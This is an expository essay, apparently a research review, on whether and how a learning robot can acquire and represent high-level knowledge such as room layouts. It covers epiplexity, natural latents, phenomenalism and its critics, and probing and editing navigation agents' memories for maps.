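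Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to polynomial-time computation, the output of a secure generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The Shannon entropy of the lamp's flashes is only 128 bits, because all the uncertainty about them lies in the key, but to such an observer they appear to contain almost a million random bits. A robot with the key could use the encryption program to predict every flash.

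They also measured the two quantities by training neural networks. The estimate of epiplexity is roughly the area between the curve of prediction errors during training and the final error. Suppose a network's prediction errors on five successive batches are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 bits. The first three exceed the final error by 5, 3 and 1 bits, so the estimate is roughly 9 bits. On pure noise the error would stay at 10 bits, so the estimate would be zero. A very simple pattern also gives a low estimate, because the error drops almost at once.

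One experiment used rows of 64 cells in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. The network had to predict the row after 48 steps from the first row. Three rules with almost equally short programs gave very different results:

- Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the network learned quickly. Both quantities were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent randomness, and the network made no progress. The time-bounded entropy was high, with no measurable epiplexity.
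- Rule 54 produces a mixture of the two. The error fell slowly throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues presented networks with chess games, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the position followed by the moves. The information is the same, but working back from a position to the moves is harder. With enough computing power, the data had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity in the harder order. At small computing budgets the difference disappeared, presumably because the networks learned only superficial statistics in either order.

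A weakness of this definition is that its time limit applies to running the program but not to finding it. If the lamp always uses the same key, a program that contains the key runs quickly and gives by far the shortest description, so the definition would select it even though no robot could have discovered it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes the general point that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle, regardless of how learning happens.

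The theorem about secure generators avoids the problem by treating the key as random, so that one program has to work for every key. But the robot doesn't know in advance which house it will enter either. If the house is also random, the best program works out the floor plan as it goes. The 150 bits of the plan then count as unpredictable information, and the epiplexity covers only what the program contains at the start, such as how rooms look in general. The two cases still differ, because the program has to work out the layout to make good predictions and can't work out the key. This distinction classifies both correctly, but it depends on what the program does rather than on its length.

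The estimates from trained networks are closer to what a learner can discover, but they have limits. The simpler of the two estimation methods is a heuristic, and typically gives values several times as high as the more rigorous one, which is two to ten times slower. The two methods mostly agree on which data have more structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a signal that takes little compute and can be used to improve a network directly during training.

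Epiplexity also describes the data and the time limit, not what a particular robot has learned. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a separate quantity for that, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden facts about its environment. A tester who knew the true floor plan could use this quantity to measure how many of the 150 bits the robot had acquired.

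### Concepts that different agents share

Another proposal starts from communication. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into those of another. A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. They call a latent *natural* if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** Once the agent knows the latent, one observation gives it no further information about another.
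2. **Redundancy.** Each observation on its own is enough to determine the latent.

A standard example is a gas in a container. Any sufficiently large region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region is practically no help in predicting their motion in a distant region. The temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

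Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, and Bob's latent meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, however different his concepts are. By redundancy, Alice's latent is information that both observations contain. Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations have in common, so it must contain that information. No other kind of latent can give this guarantee, because Bob might use either observation as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be a function of that observation. If both agents have natural latents, each can work out the other's from their own.

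The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether each batch came up mostly heads. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

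For the robot, the two observations could be a full tour of a room on Monday and another on Tuesday. Suppose there are two possible layouts and three possible wallpapers, all equally likely. The layout alone satisfies redundancy, because each tour reveals it. But it fails mediation, because the tours also share the wallpaper, which carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The natural latent is the layout and the wallpaper together. If someone repapers the room at random on Monday night, the tours share only the layout, which is then a natural latent by itself.

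This is an attractive answer to the problem of the scratch. Redecorating a wall does not move it, so comparing observations from before and after picks out the layout without anyone having to declare that only touch matters. But someone still has to choose which observations to compare. If two cameras film the same screen of static at the same moment, the arrangement of dots is a natural latent, because it can be determined from either view and accounts for everything the views share. Counting it as one is arguably correct, since either view could be used to predict the other.

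Often no exact natural latent exists. If each tour covers only half of the room, neither reveals the whole layout. Two single readings from a piece of sandpaper are related because both depend on its roughness, but neither reading is enough to determine the roughness. With two batches of 500 readings, each batch might be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping readings this way because it gives much better limits on the error. The guarantee also fails if the agents make different predictions, or if Bob's latent leaves some of the connection between the observations unexplained.

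The encrypted lamp is a problem here too. Each day's flashes determine the key, and the key explains how the days are related, so the key is a natural latent for an agent with unlimited computing power. If Bob uses the raw flashes as his latent, the theorem correctly implies that Alice's key is a function of them, but Bob has no practical way to calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work hard to discover which words refer to which latents, but this would be infeasible for the lamp.

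### Short descriptions and useful ones

The table gives the verdict of each proposal on all five cases. For the lamp, the robot does not have the key.

| Proposal | Room layout | Smoothness | Pixel parity | Arrangement of static | Encrypted lamp | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | Admits, along with the wallpaper | Admits | Excludes | Excludes | Admits, if models may include ciphers | The permitted models |
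| Dennett's real patterns | Admits | Admits | Excludes | Excludes | Admits | How much noise to accept |
| Epiplexity | Admits, if the best program has to work it out | Admits on the same terms | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes, if the key counts as random | The time limit and what counts as random |
| Natural latents | Admits, alone only if the decoration changes | Admits, given enough readings | Excludes | Excludes, unless two views share it | Admits | Which observations to compare |

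Sophistication and Dennett's criterion give "regularity" in Ring's description a fairly exact meaning. Epiplexity partly defines "detect", because it accounts for the agent's computing time. Natural latents partly define "removed from the raw signals", since a feature that the robot could recover from Monday's readings or from Tuesday's doesn't depend on either set in particular.

None of them defines "exploit" precisely. If no part of the robot can consult a perfectly compressed record of its tour, that record is no more useful to it than the raw log. The number of bits needed to record a fact is also a poor guide to how much the fact matters for action. Recording whether the only door is locked takes 1 bit, while recording the wall patterns takes 850. Dennett comes closest to including use, because his observers place bets and consider how dangerous a mistake would be, but their bets don't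 change which dot comes next.

A robot's actions change what it observes, but the shortest description of a recorded tour only has to cover the commands the robot actually gave. If the robot spent the tour rolling up and down beside one wall, a model that included nothing more than a step from its path could fit the record perfectly but be useless for planning a route to the door. Ring's forecasts, by contrast, cover what would happen if the robot turned and rolled somewhere else.

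## Whether claims about rooms reduce to predictions of sensation

A forecast is about what the robot would sense if it behaved in a certain way, even if it never does. Ring's *predictive knowledge hypothesis*, a much bolder claim based on this feature, holds that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own sensorimotor stream. On this view, "The cat is on the mat" means roughly "If I carried out certain actions, I would make certain observations." The robot's wall forecast would then be all that "There is a wall" could mean to the robot, rather than just evidence of a wall.

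It is easy to confuse three different claims here:

- Agents find out about rooms only through their sensors and actions.
- Forecasts can represent what an agent knows about rooms.
- Statements about rooms mean nothing more than predictions of sensation.

None of these claims establishes the next. A detective may learn of a burglary only through footprints and broken glass, but "Someone broke in" is not a statement about footprints. Likewise, a map can represent a city in ink, but "The station is north of the river" is not a statement about ink. Ring's layers of forecasts support the claim about representation, at least for walls and doorways, but his hypothesis also needs the claim about meaning.

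### The keys in the pocket

Ring's argument starts from an everyday example, which one can set out in five steps:

1. I can check the statement "My keys are in my pocket." They are there if I can put my hand in my pocket and find them.
2. This check amounts to a prediction that I would feel my keys if I reached in.
3. I can estimate how probable it is that the prediction will come true. If my estimate is high, I can express it by saying that my keys are in my pocket.
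4. Therefore, knowing that my keys are in my pocket is the same as predicting that I would feel them if I searched.
5. All knowledge works this way, including the knowledge of what counts as a key or a pocket.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. People often say one thing because they are confident of another. Someone who sees wet umbrellas coming through the door may say it is raining, without meaning that the umbrellas are wet. The prediction also leaves out much of what the statement tells a listener, such as that the keys are not on the kitchen table and will rattle if the trousers go into the washing machine. Ring can add these predictions, since his hypothesis allows a set of them, but he doesn't explain which ones belong to the set.

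The fifth step is harder still. Ring treats the claim that most people like ice cream as a prediction that we would notice an improvement in someone's mood after giving them some. This turns a claim about someone else's enjoyment into a prediction about what I will see on their face. Statements about the past raise another difficulty. Visitors to CYC were asked to confirm, for example, that Frank Nelson appeared on *I Love Lucy*. I can predict what I would find if I looked up the cast. If every recording and record of the cast disappeared, I could no longer make that prediction, but Nelson would still have appeared on the programme.

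The same difficulty arises if someone removes a pillar from the robot's room. Once the robot has corrected its forecasts, they are the same as they would be if the pillar had never existed, so "There was a pillar here yesterday" must mean something other than a prediction about the robot's future readings. This objection applies only to the claim about meaning, not to an account of what agents can learn, because no agent can learn about a past event that has left no trace in the world or in its memory.

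Ring offers all this as a hypothesis. He considers it "not inconceivable" that agents could eventually represent even ancient Rome this way, but says nobody yet knows whether forecasts can capture all the knowledge an agent might need.

Sutton proposes a more cautious principle in another short note, *Self Verification, The Key to AI*, where he writes that an AI can acquire and keep knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. This is a requirement for keeping knowledge correct, and one can accept it without any theory of meaning. In his note about doorways and chairs, Sutton points out that "There is a book on the table" is easy to say, but even a small part of its verification, such as the sights and touches involved in picking up the book, is very complex to express. An agent can often ignore these details when planning. This suggests that a statement and its verification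 differ, although Sutton also writes that the tests specify what the statement "really means in detail".

### From Berkeley to Lewis

In *An Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709), the philosopher George Berkeley argued that we judge distance by expecting touch. A near point and a far point in the same line of sight affect the same spot in the eye, so he concluded that we can't see distance directly. He thought we learn from experience that certain visual impressions, such as faintness, mean we would have to move a certain way before we could touch the object. Ring's robot judges obstacle distance from its camera image in nearly the same way.

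This theory is about learned expectations. Berkeley added a claim about meaning a year later, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). When he says that his writing table exists, he means that he sees and feels it. If he says so when he is out of his study, he means that he would perceive it if he were there, or that some other mind perceives it now. *Phenomenalism* is the later name for the view that statements about physical things amount to statements about actual and possible experiences.

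The American philosopher C. I. Lewis held a view that closely resembles Ring's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he thought that statements about reality entail, and follow from, an indefinitely large set of statements about what we would experience if we received certain sensory cues and carried out certain tests. Each has roughly the form "Given S, if I do A, E will follow." In Ring's terms, S is the agent's state, A is an option, and E is the outcome the forecast predicts. Lewis also thought that only an active being can have knowledge, and that the main function of knowledge is to help that being get from the present to a future it wants.

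However, Lewis's set of predictions is open-ended, whereas Ring defines a wall through one chain of forecasts that ends with a sensation at a fingertip. By Lewis's standard, that chain is one of indefinitely many tests for a wall.

### Numb fingers

Roderick Chisholm and W. V. Quine, two of phenomenalism's best-known critics, were among Lewis's graduate students at Harvard. Chisholm's *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948) argues against the claim that a statement about a physical thing entails any prediction of experience.

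His argument applies to Ring's keys. Suppose that "My keys are in my pocket" entails "If I reach in, I will feel keys." Anything that follows from a statement also follows from that statement combined with any other, so the prediction should still follow if we add "My fingers are numb." But it doesn't, because if my keys are in my pocket and my fingers are numb, I could reach in and feel nothing. The statement about the keys therefore does not entail the prediction by itself.

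The obvious repair is to predict that I will feel keys if I reach in *and my fingers are working normally*. But fingers are physical things too, so a phenomenalist has to translate this condition into predictions of experience. I could test my fingers by pressing them against a table, but the test works only if there is a table there, and checking the table raises the same problem. Ring maintains that his reduction is not circular, because everything ends in predictions about raw experience. His definitions do end there, but only because they leave out the conditions under which the sensors work.

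Suppose the wire to the robot's touch sensor comes loose, so that the sensor always reads 0. Once the robot has adjusted, its touch forecast will be 0 everywhere. Nothing will count as adjacent, so by Ring's definitions the house will have no walls, rooms or doorways. The forecasts will correctly predict the sensor's readings, but the robot will still get stuck whenever it rolls into a wall.

Lewis replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948), insisting that the predictions are only probable. If my keys are in my pocket and I reach in, then *in all probability* I will feel them. A probability depends on the information one starts from, so further information can change it without showing that the original figure was wrong. If my fingers are numb on one occasion in a hundred and I otherwise always find the keys, the probability of feeling them is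 0.99 given only that they are there, and 0 given that my fingers are also numb.

This answers Chisholm's argument as it stands, but it creates another problem. The probability of 0.99 depends on how often my fingers are numb. For someone who works in a cold store and has numb fingers half the time, it would be 0.5. That person and I mean the same thing by "My keys are in my pocket," so the probability can't be part of what the sentence means.

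This dependence is not a problem for learned expectations, because a forecast is an average over the conditions the agent actually meets. The worker in the cold store *should* expect to feel the keys less often. An agent can also learn different forecasts for different conditions, as long as its state includes some evidence of which conditions it is in, such as having just felt nothing when it touched a table.

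The robot with the loose wire has a harder task. It can command its wheels to roll forward and see that the camera image doesn't change, which is some evidence that its sensor is broken. But to conclude that the wall is still there and the sensor has failed, it needs an idea of a wall that doesn't consist only of predictions about touch. Chisholm's objection therefore gives designers a practical reason to base the idea of a wall on several senses, even if they don't care about meaning.

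According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, Chisholm held that empirical knowledge rests on certainties about how things appear to us. One can consistently accept this and still deny that statements about things can be translated into statements about appearances.

### Which belief to give up

Quine made a more general objection in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that we can't test statements about the world against experience one at a time, because only many of them together imply anything about what we will experience. If I reach into my coat pocket and feel no keys, I can give up the belief that my keys are in my coat. But I can also keep it and conclude that my fingers are numb or that I have put on someone else's coat. Adding probabilities doesn't give the statement about the keys its own set of predictions, because the probability of feeling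 them depends on these other beliefs too.

Forecasts escape this objection only when they are about a sensor's reading. If the robot predicts a touch reading of 1, extends its finger and gets a 0, its forecast was off by 1, whatever else the robot believes. But the reading doesn't settle whether there was a wall in front of the robot, because the robot can explain away the 0 in as many ways as I can explain away the evidence about my keys.

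The same problem arises in the higher layers, where forecasts depend on other forecasts. Suppose the robot predicts that it can roll a long way beside the wall on its right, but its option stops after four steps. The wall may have ended, the robot may have misjudged its distance from the wall, or the option may have stopped by chance. The robot can measure the error in its forecast, but it can't tell from this one run which of its estimates to correct.

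For learned expectations, Quine's objection is a practical difficulty that more experience can often resolve. It seems decisive against the claim about meaning, at least if each statement is supposed to have its own translation. A defender could reply that everything the robot knows, taken as a whole, still reduces to predictions. This reply is compatible with Quine's argument, but it doesn't explain what "There is a doorway ahead" means on its own, which Ring's definition of a doorway was supposed to do.

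### Computing every forecast from a one-step model

A different objection grants that forecasts can represent rooms but questions whether an agent needs them. Suppose the robot has an exact one-step model and always knows the complete state of its world. It can then calculate every forecast by adding up what it would collect on each future step. For a world with N states and an option with policy π, let

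- P be the N × N table, or matrix, of the probabilities that one step of the policy leads from each state to each other state
- B be the matrix with the stopping probabilities β on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere
- I be the *identity matrix*, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere
- **c** be the list of expected cumulating values on the next step from each state
- **z** be the list of termination values

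The forecast for every state, written as a list **f**, then satisfies

**f** = **c** + P[B**z** + (I − B)**f**]

Solving for **f** gives

**f** = [I − P(I − B)]⁻¹(**c** + PB**z**) = Σₖ [P(I − B)]ᵏ(**c** + PB**z**), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term of the sum is the expected contribution of one future step, allowing for the chance that the option has already stopped. The sum is finite if the option is certain to stop eventually. In his appendix, Ring derives his rule for updating forecasts from a similar sum, except that his options can stop before the first step.

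The corridor example shows that this works. The terms, with entries for distances of 1, 2 and 3 steps from the wall, are (1, 1, 1), (0, 0.9, 0.9) and (0, 0, 0.81), and all later terms are zero. Their sum is (1, 1.9, 2.71), the same as the forecasts calculated step by step.

The robot needs no further information to calculate forecasts about other forecasts. If **r** lists the touch reading in each state, the touch forecast is P_extend **r**, and the touch-left forecast is P_left P_extend **r**. Options with learned policies take more work, but the robot can calculate the best policy from the same model. So it could calculate every forecast in Ring's construction without learning any of them from experience.

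Ring asks whether the hierarchy could be flattened into a single one-step model, and whether that would make the hierarchy superfluous. He answers no to both. The first answer is wrong for an agent with an exact model and a complete state. It is also strange, because Ring's hypothesis requires high-level statements to reduce to predictions about raw experience, so flattening must be possible in principle, even if no agent would ever do it.

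Ring's second answer, that the layers are a scaffold of knowledge that supports further learning, is better. A robot that already has the touch-adjacent forecast can learn obstacle distance by counting the steps until that forecast is high. Without it, the robot would have to discover which of the many combinations of images and turns belong together. The tests in which Schaul and Ring withheld half of the situations also give some evidence that layers make learning easier.

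If layers of abstraction were only a scaffold for learning, an agent with an exact model and unlimited computing time would not need them. Any agent we are likely to build would still need them, because its experience and computing power are limited. It never finishes learning, and it has to act before it could add up thousands of future steps.

A stronger reply to the objection is that giving the robot a complete state assumes too much. To predict what it would see if it turned around and rolled through the door behind it, the robot's state has to contain the position of that door and something about the room beyond. If a floor plan takes 150 bits to describe, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁴⁵. A complete state must specify the right one, or at least how probable each one is. Flattening therefore moves knowledge of the layout into the state without eliminating it. The robot still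 has to acquire that knowledge from its raw readings, which was the problem the layers were meant to solve.

### The same wall again

Alex Kearney and Oliver Oxton argue in *Making Meaning* that a forecast "slurs over all experience", so an agent that has only forecasts can't tell that the wall it has just bumped into is the one it bumped into 10 or 100 steps ago. It can only tell how well its present observation fits what it has learned to expect in similar situations.

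Kearney and Oxton base their argument on the philosopher C. S. Peirce's three categories, which they call sensation, perception and generality. Smoke is a sensation, and connecting it with fire is perception. Generality is the application of a general idea to a particular case, such as concluding that *this* smoke comes from a campfire, not a forest fire. They identify raw observations with sensation and a learned forecast with perception, but find nothing in a forecast that corresponds to generality.

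They also say that reasoning about objects in terms of predictions has proved exceptionally difficult, citing a master's thesis that Sutton supervised. In that thesis, *Investigating Experience*, Koop (2008) tried to represent part of what infants learn about objects, using a series of very small artificial worlds.

In the simplest case, the agent took no actions and observed a single bit that rarely changed, like an infant staring at a ball. After seven 1s in a row, the agent's prediction of another 1 reached 0.97. When the bit changed to 0, the prediction dropped to 0.40 and then to 0.12. This sudden error corresponds to the infant's surprise when the ball disappears. When the bit was random, the prediction stayed at 0.50 and no change caused a sudden error.

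Koop then added actions that correspond to looking away. The agent predicted what it would see if it looked at the ball's position again. In an example run, the ball disappeared while the agent was looking elsewhere. The prediction stayed above 0.9 for the next few steps, then fell to 0.23 when the agent looked back.

Finally, the action that revealed the ball could be any one of four, and the agent predicted the result of a random search. The search ended when the agent found the ball or had tried every action a set number of times. Its prediction of finding the ball rose from 0.50 to about 0.95. On Koop's account, knowing that a ball is behind a screen means knowing that one could do something, or get someone else to do something, to make it appear.

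She also considered objects too large to see all at once. An agent with a view of 4 by 4 squares can't always tell whether it is looking at part of an E or an F. It can distinguish them by predicting which pattern it would find if it searched for the rest of the letter.

These examples show that an agent can use predictions to represent something it can't currently see, and that the representation need not depend on a particular way of finding it. This goes beyond recording sensations. However, Koop designed the worlds, searches and pattern detectors by hand, and she describes the result as an exploration rather than a full model of the concept of an object. She also deliberately leaves aside the question of what it all truly means, so her work supports the claim about representation without depending on the claim about meaning.

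Her examples do not deal with duplicates. If someone replaces the ball with a toy train, the agent's search will end in an unexpected sensation, but if the replacement is an identical ball, the search will end as the agent predicted. The agent has represented that *a* ball is behind the screen, but not that it is the same ball as before.

This supports Kearney and Oxton's objection, though they state it too strongly. A forecast averages only over situations the agent's features can't distinguish. If those features include a memory of recent events, the forecast can differ between a wall the robot has just touched and a similar one it hasn't. The deeper difficulty is that a forecast assigns a number to one situation, whereas "This is the wall I touched before" relates two situations.

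A robot could be in either of two buildings. In one, four identical rooms surround a courtyard, each with a door to the next, so a robot that goes through four doors is back where it started. In the other, a very tall tower, the same rooms climb in a gentle spiral, so four doors lead to the room above the first. If the robot can't sense the slope, its sensorimotor data will be the same in both buildings for as long as it keeps climbing in the tower, so it can't tell whether it is touching the same wall again or a different one.

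Ring cites the philosopher William James to support the idea that two things are usefully distinct only if the same series of actions can lead to different observations. By that standard, the robot has nothing to be wrong about. But if it had a piece of chalk, it could mark a wall, go through four doors, and look for the mark. It would find the mark in the courtyard but not in the tower. An agent with suitable actions and a memory of what it has done can therefore make predictions that depend on whether a wall is the same one.

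This supports the claim about representation, but not the claim about meaning. The robot in the courtyard was touching the same wall before it had any chalk, and it would be very odd if "This is the same wall" acquired its meaning when someone handed the robot the chalk. The chalk test can also give the wrong result, since someone in the tower could copy the mark onto the wall upstairs.

Kearney and Oxton suggest that agents may need models that relate many predictions to one another, so that they can compare one context with another. They attribute the problem to how these systems organise what they learn rather than to the learning methods, but they don't build such a model. One example would be a map with a separate entry for each room. Two entries could contain exactly the same forecasts, and the robot could still try to work out which of the two rooms it was in. The entries themselves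 would not be predictions of any signal, so a robot with such a map would have more than a collection of forecasts.

### Two robots with different wheels

Ring points out that a forecast of distance is subjective and would differ for a robot with wheels of a different diameter. Suppose a small robot rolls 5 centimetres per step and a large robot, with wheels twice the size, rolls 10. Both stand in a doorway facing a wall 2 metres away. If their options never stop early, the small robot's forecast is 40 steps and the large robot's is 20.

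If all knowledge is private, the two robots neither agree nor disagree about the wall, because their forecasts are about different sensorimotor streams. Copying one robot's knowledge into the other would also be of little use. With the small robot's knowledge, the large robot would expect to reach the wall after 40 steps but would hit it after 20. Even a copied definition could cause problems. A room 3 metres by 4 has an area of 4,800 in the small robot's units and 1,200 in the large robot's, so if both defined a small room as one with an area below 2,000, they would classify this room differently.

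But the two sets of forecasts have much in common. Both robots can know that one wall is nearer than another, that a room is twice as long as it is wide, which rooms have doors between them, and how many doors lie on the way to the kitchen. The comparisons of length hold only if each robot's steps are equally long everywhere. Ring notes that forecasts also reflect slippery floors and thick carpet, and a carpet might slow one robot more than the other, but the connections between rooms would stay the same. These shared facts are roughly what Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents would pick out, since a full tour by either robot would reveal them.

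The robots can also learn to translate. After comparing forecasts at a few walls, the large robot could discover that it should halve the small robot's numbers. If the options stop with probability 0.1 at each step, the forecasts are 9.85 and 8.78 and the rule is more complicated. The small robot's forecast a and the large robot's forecast b are then related by

a = 2b − b²/10

With b = 8.78, this gives 9.85. When the small robot reports that a wall in another room is 40 steps from the door, the large robot can predict that it will need 20 steps, and check the prediction.

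Agents can therefore share knowledge even when their representations are private. Sutton wanted an AI to maintain its own representations, "perhaps different from those of others", and he observed that builders of shared databases have great trouble getting people to use terms the same way. The robots don't need to use the same numbers, as long as each can test its translation of what the other reports.

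The translation works at every wall because the walls stay in place and one robot's wheels are twice the size of the other's. Neither robot needs to know this to use the rule, and neither predicts the size of its wheels. But an engineer who knows that the wall is 2 metres from the doorway can work out what both robots should predict, and can do the same for a third robot with wheels of another size before anyone builds it. The engineer could not do this from predictions about the small robot's stream without some further fact about its wheels.

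## Testing a trained agent for high-level knowledge

An engineer who knows where the walls are can test whether a robot knows too. This would be easy with Ring's robot, because Ring named every forecast. In a trained neural network, the engineer sees only a list of unlabelled numbers that change as the agent moves, and has to find out whether some of them amount to knowledge of a room.

Ring's phrase "detect and exploit" suggests a test for each verb. If the agent has detected the layout of a room, an engineer should be able to work out the layout from the agent's internal state. If the agent can exploit the layout, changing that state to represent a different room should make the agent act appropriately for that room. For example, if an engineer changes a robot's memory so that it represents the door as being on the left, the robot should turn left to leave.

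### Reading a layout out of a network

To test for detection, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts some property of the world from the agent's internal state. They record the state at many moments, note where the door was each time, and train the probe on these pairs. Training the probe doesn't change the agent. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results.

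A probe can succeed by memorising its training examples, which reveals little about the agent's knowledge. If the state consists of 3,000 numbers, a linear probe has 3,000 weights and can nearly always fit 3,000 examples perfectly, even if the door positions are random. The engineer therefore has to test the probe in houses it was not trained on.

The probe may also work out knowledge that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a robot's memory is just a log of its last thousand readings. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the room from this log, even though the robot had not done so itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that with this kind of training it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe, or the combination of the two. Keeping the probe simple helps. It also helps to train an identical probe on an untrained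 network that receives the same readings, because whatever that probe can predict does not depend on anything the agent learned.

Another possibility is that the probe has learned what houses are usually like. Most have corridors with parallel walls, so a probe could draw a plausible floor plan without information about the particular house. To measure this, the engineer can shuffle the floor plans among the houses and train a second probe on the mismatched pairs. Only the original probe's improvement over the second is evidence about the agent.

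These controls still don't show that the agent uses the information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe may be able to predict many different descriptions of the world from the same network, so its success doesn't reveal which of them the network relies on. The result can also depend on how the tester labels the answer. For example, probes of networks that play Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, give different results if the tester swaps the colour labels according to whose turn it is.

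A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two numbers in the state are each 0 or 1, and the door is on the left when they are equal and on the right otherwise. No linear probe can predict the door's position from these numbers, although the agent might still use them.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that sensed only their own motion. Each agent started in a simulated copy of a real house that it had never visited. It knew the coordinates of a goal, given as distances north and west of its starting position, and had to get there. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop to signal arrival. It could discover a wall only by trying to move forward and failing to move as usual.

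The agent was a recurrent neural network with no component designed to hold a map. Wijmans and colleagues rewarded it for approaching and reaching the goal. In new houses it reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0 per cent). Its routes were less efficient, scoring 62.9 per cent against 83 per cent for the agent with the camera. On this measure, a 16-metre route scores 62.5 per cent if the shortest route is 10 metres. A simple program that headed for the goal and followed any wall it hit scored 46 per cent, even though the experimenters told it the better direction to turn.

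Without memory, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until its memory covered about a thousand steps, during which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. A linear probe of the agent's memory also detected whether the agent had just collided with something, with 98 per cent accuracy on new data. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96 per cent accuracy.

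After an agent had reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues put a second agent at the same starting point and gave it the first agent's final memory. The second agent had the same design and the same poor senses, but its routes were 85 per cent efficient. It cut out detours that the first agent had made, and sometimes went through parts of the house that the first agent had never visited. It did equally well when it had to travel from the goal back to the start, which a memorised list of commands would not explain.

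The transferred memory accounts for only part of the 22-point improvement, however. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network that had followed the same path, scored about 72 per cent. This is 9 points better than the original agent but 13 points lower than the agents that received the trained agent's memory. That 13-point difference is still large, and the comparison with the untrained network shows that it depends on what the first agent had learned.

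Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area that both it and the true plan marked by the area that at least one of them marked. The average score was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones. The memory clearly contains information about the layout, but the floor plans are rough. If a drawing with the average trained score marked as much area as the true plan, it would miss about half of the right area. When an agent had walked beside one wall, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that this requires knowledge of typical houses as well as the agent's memory.

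The researchers conclude that the agents build and use maps. The evidence that they build something like a map seems stronger than the evidence that they use it, because the second agent was trained to use inherited memories. The memory also seems selective. Probes recovered the agent's past positions less accurately when those positions were on detours, which suggests that the agent keeps mainly what helps it reach its present goal. A record of the route that left out detours would explain why the second agent avoided them, but not why it could cut through unvisited areas.

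Wijmans and colleagues, however, found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents that had a depth camera, even though these agents had all the information the blind ones had and more. They guess that the camera makes simpler solutions possible. An agent can evidently navigate a house very well without a floor plan that this kind of probe can recover.

### Altering what an agent remembers

Later studies have intervened more directly. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes inserting a memory that produced efficient behaviour into a recurrent navigation agent, then randomising either the parts that seem most closely related to navigation or the remaining parts.

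*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports results for a procedure of this kind. Agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution when they started from an empty memory, and about 50 when they started with the inserted memory. When the experimenters randomised the dimensions their analysis had ranked as most correlated and left the rest of the memory intact, the agents again needed about 250 steps.

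This shows that the agents use those parts of their memory, which no probe could establish. But it does not show that those parts represent a layout, because a stored instruction such as "go left, then right" would also save 200 steps, and scrambling it would also add those steps back.

A better test would edit the robot's memory of the layout without destroying any of it. Suppose an engineer finds the part of the memory that represents a door and changes it to put the door on the right instead of the left. The robot's routes to the kitchen behind the door and to a charging station in the kitchen should change, but its route to a bathroom at the other end of the house should stay the same. A robot that had merely stored a route to the kitchen would probably change only that route. As a control, the engineer could change the memory by the same amount in a random direction, which should not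 move the remembered door.

Richens and colleagues argue that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly whenever someone edits its picture of the world assumes that it already has a causal model of the world. The risk seems real if the tester keeps trying edits until one produces sensible behaviour and then calls that part of the memory a map. It is smaller if the tester uses a probe to find where the memory represents the door and then tries the edit on several goals not used in the search.

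### Recovering a model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues avoid the agent's internal state altogether. They prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its choices can recover a model of its environment. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
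- The agent observes the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The tester recovers the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that rolling forward on a slippery floor works with probability 0.8. The robot has to try this step ten times, and can choose between two goals: to succeed at most k times, or to succeed more than k times. Its first command commits it to one of them. If k is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68 and is the better choice. If k is 8, "at most 8" is better, with a probability of 0.62. A competent robot therefore changes its first command when k goes from 7 to 8, and the tester can infer that the step works about eight times in ten. For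 a true probability P, the error of the tester's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

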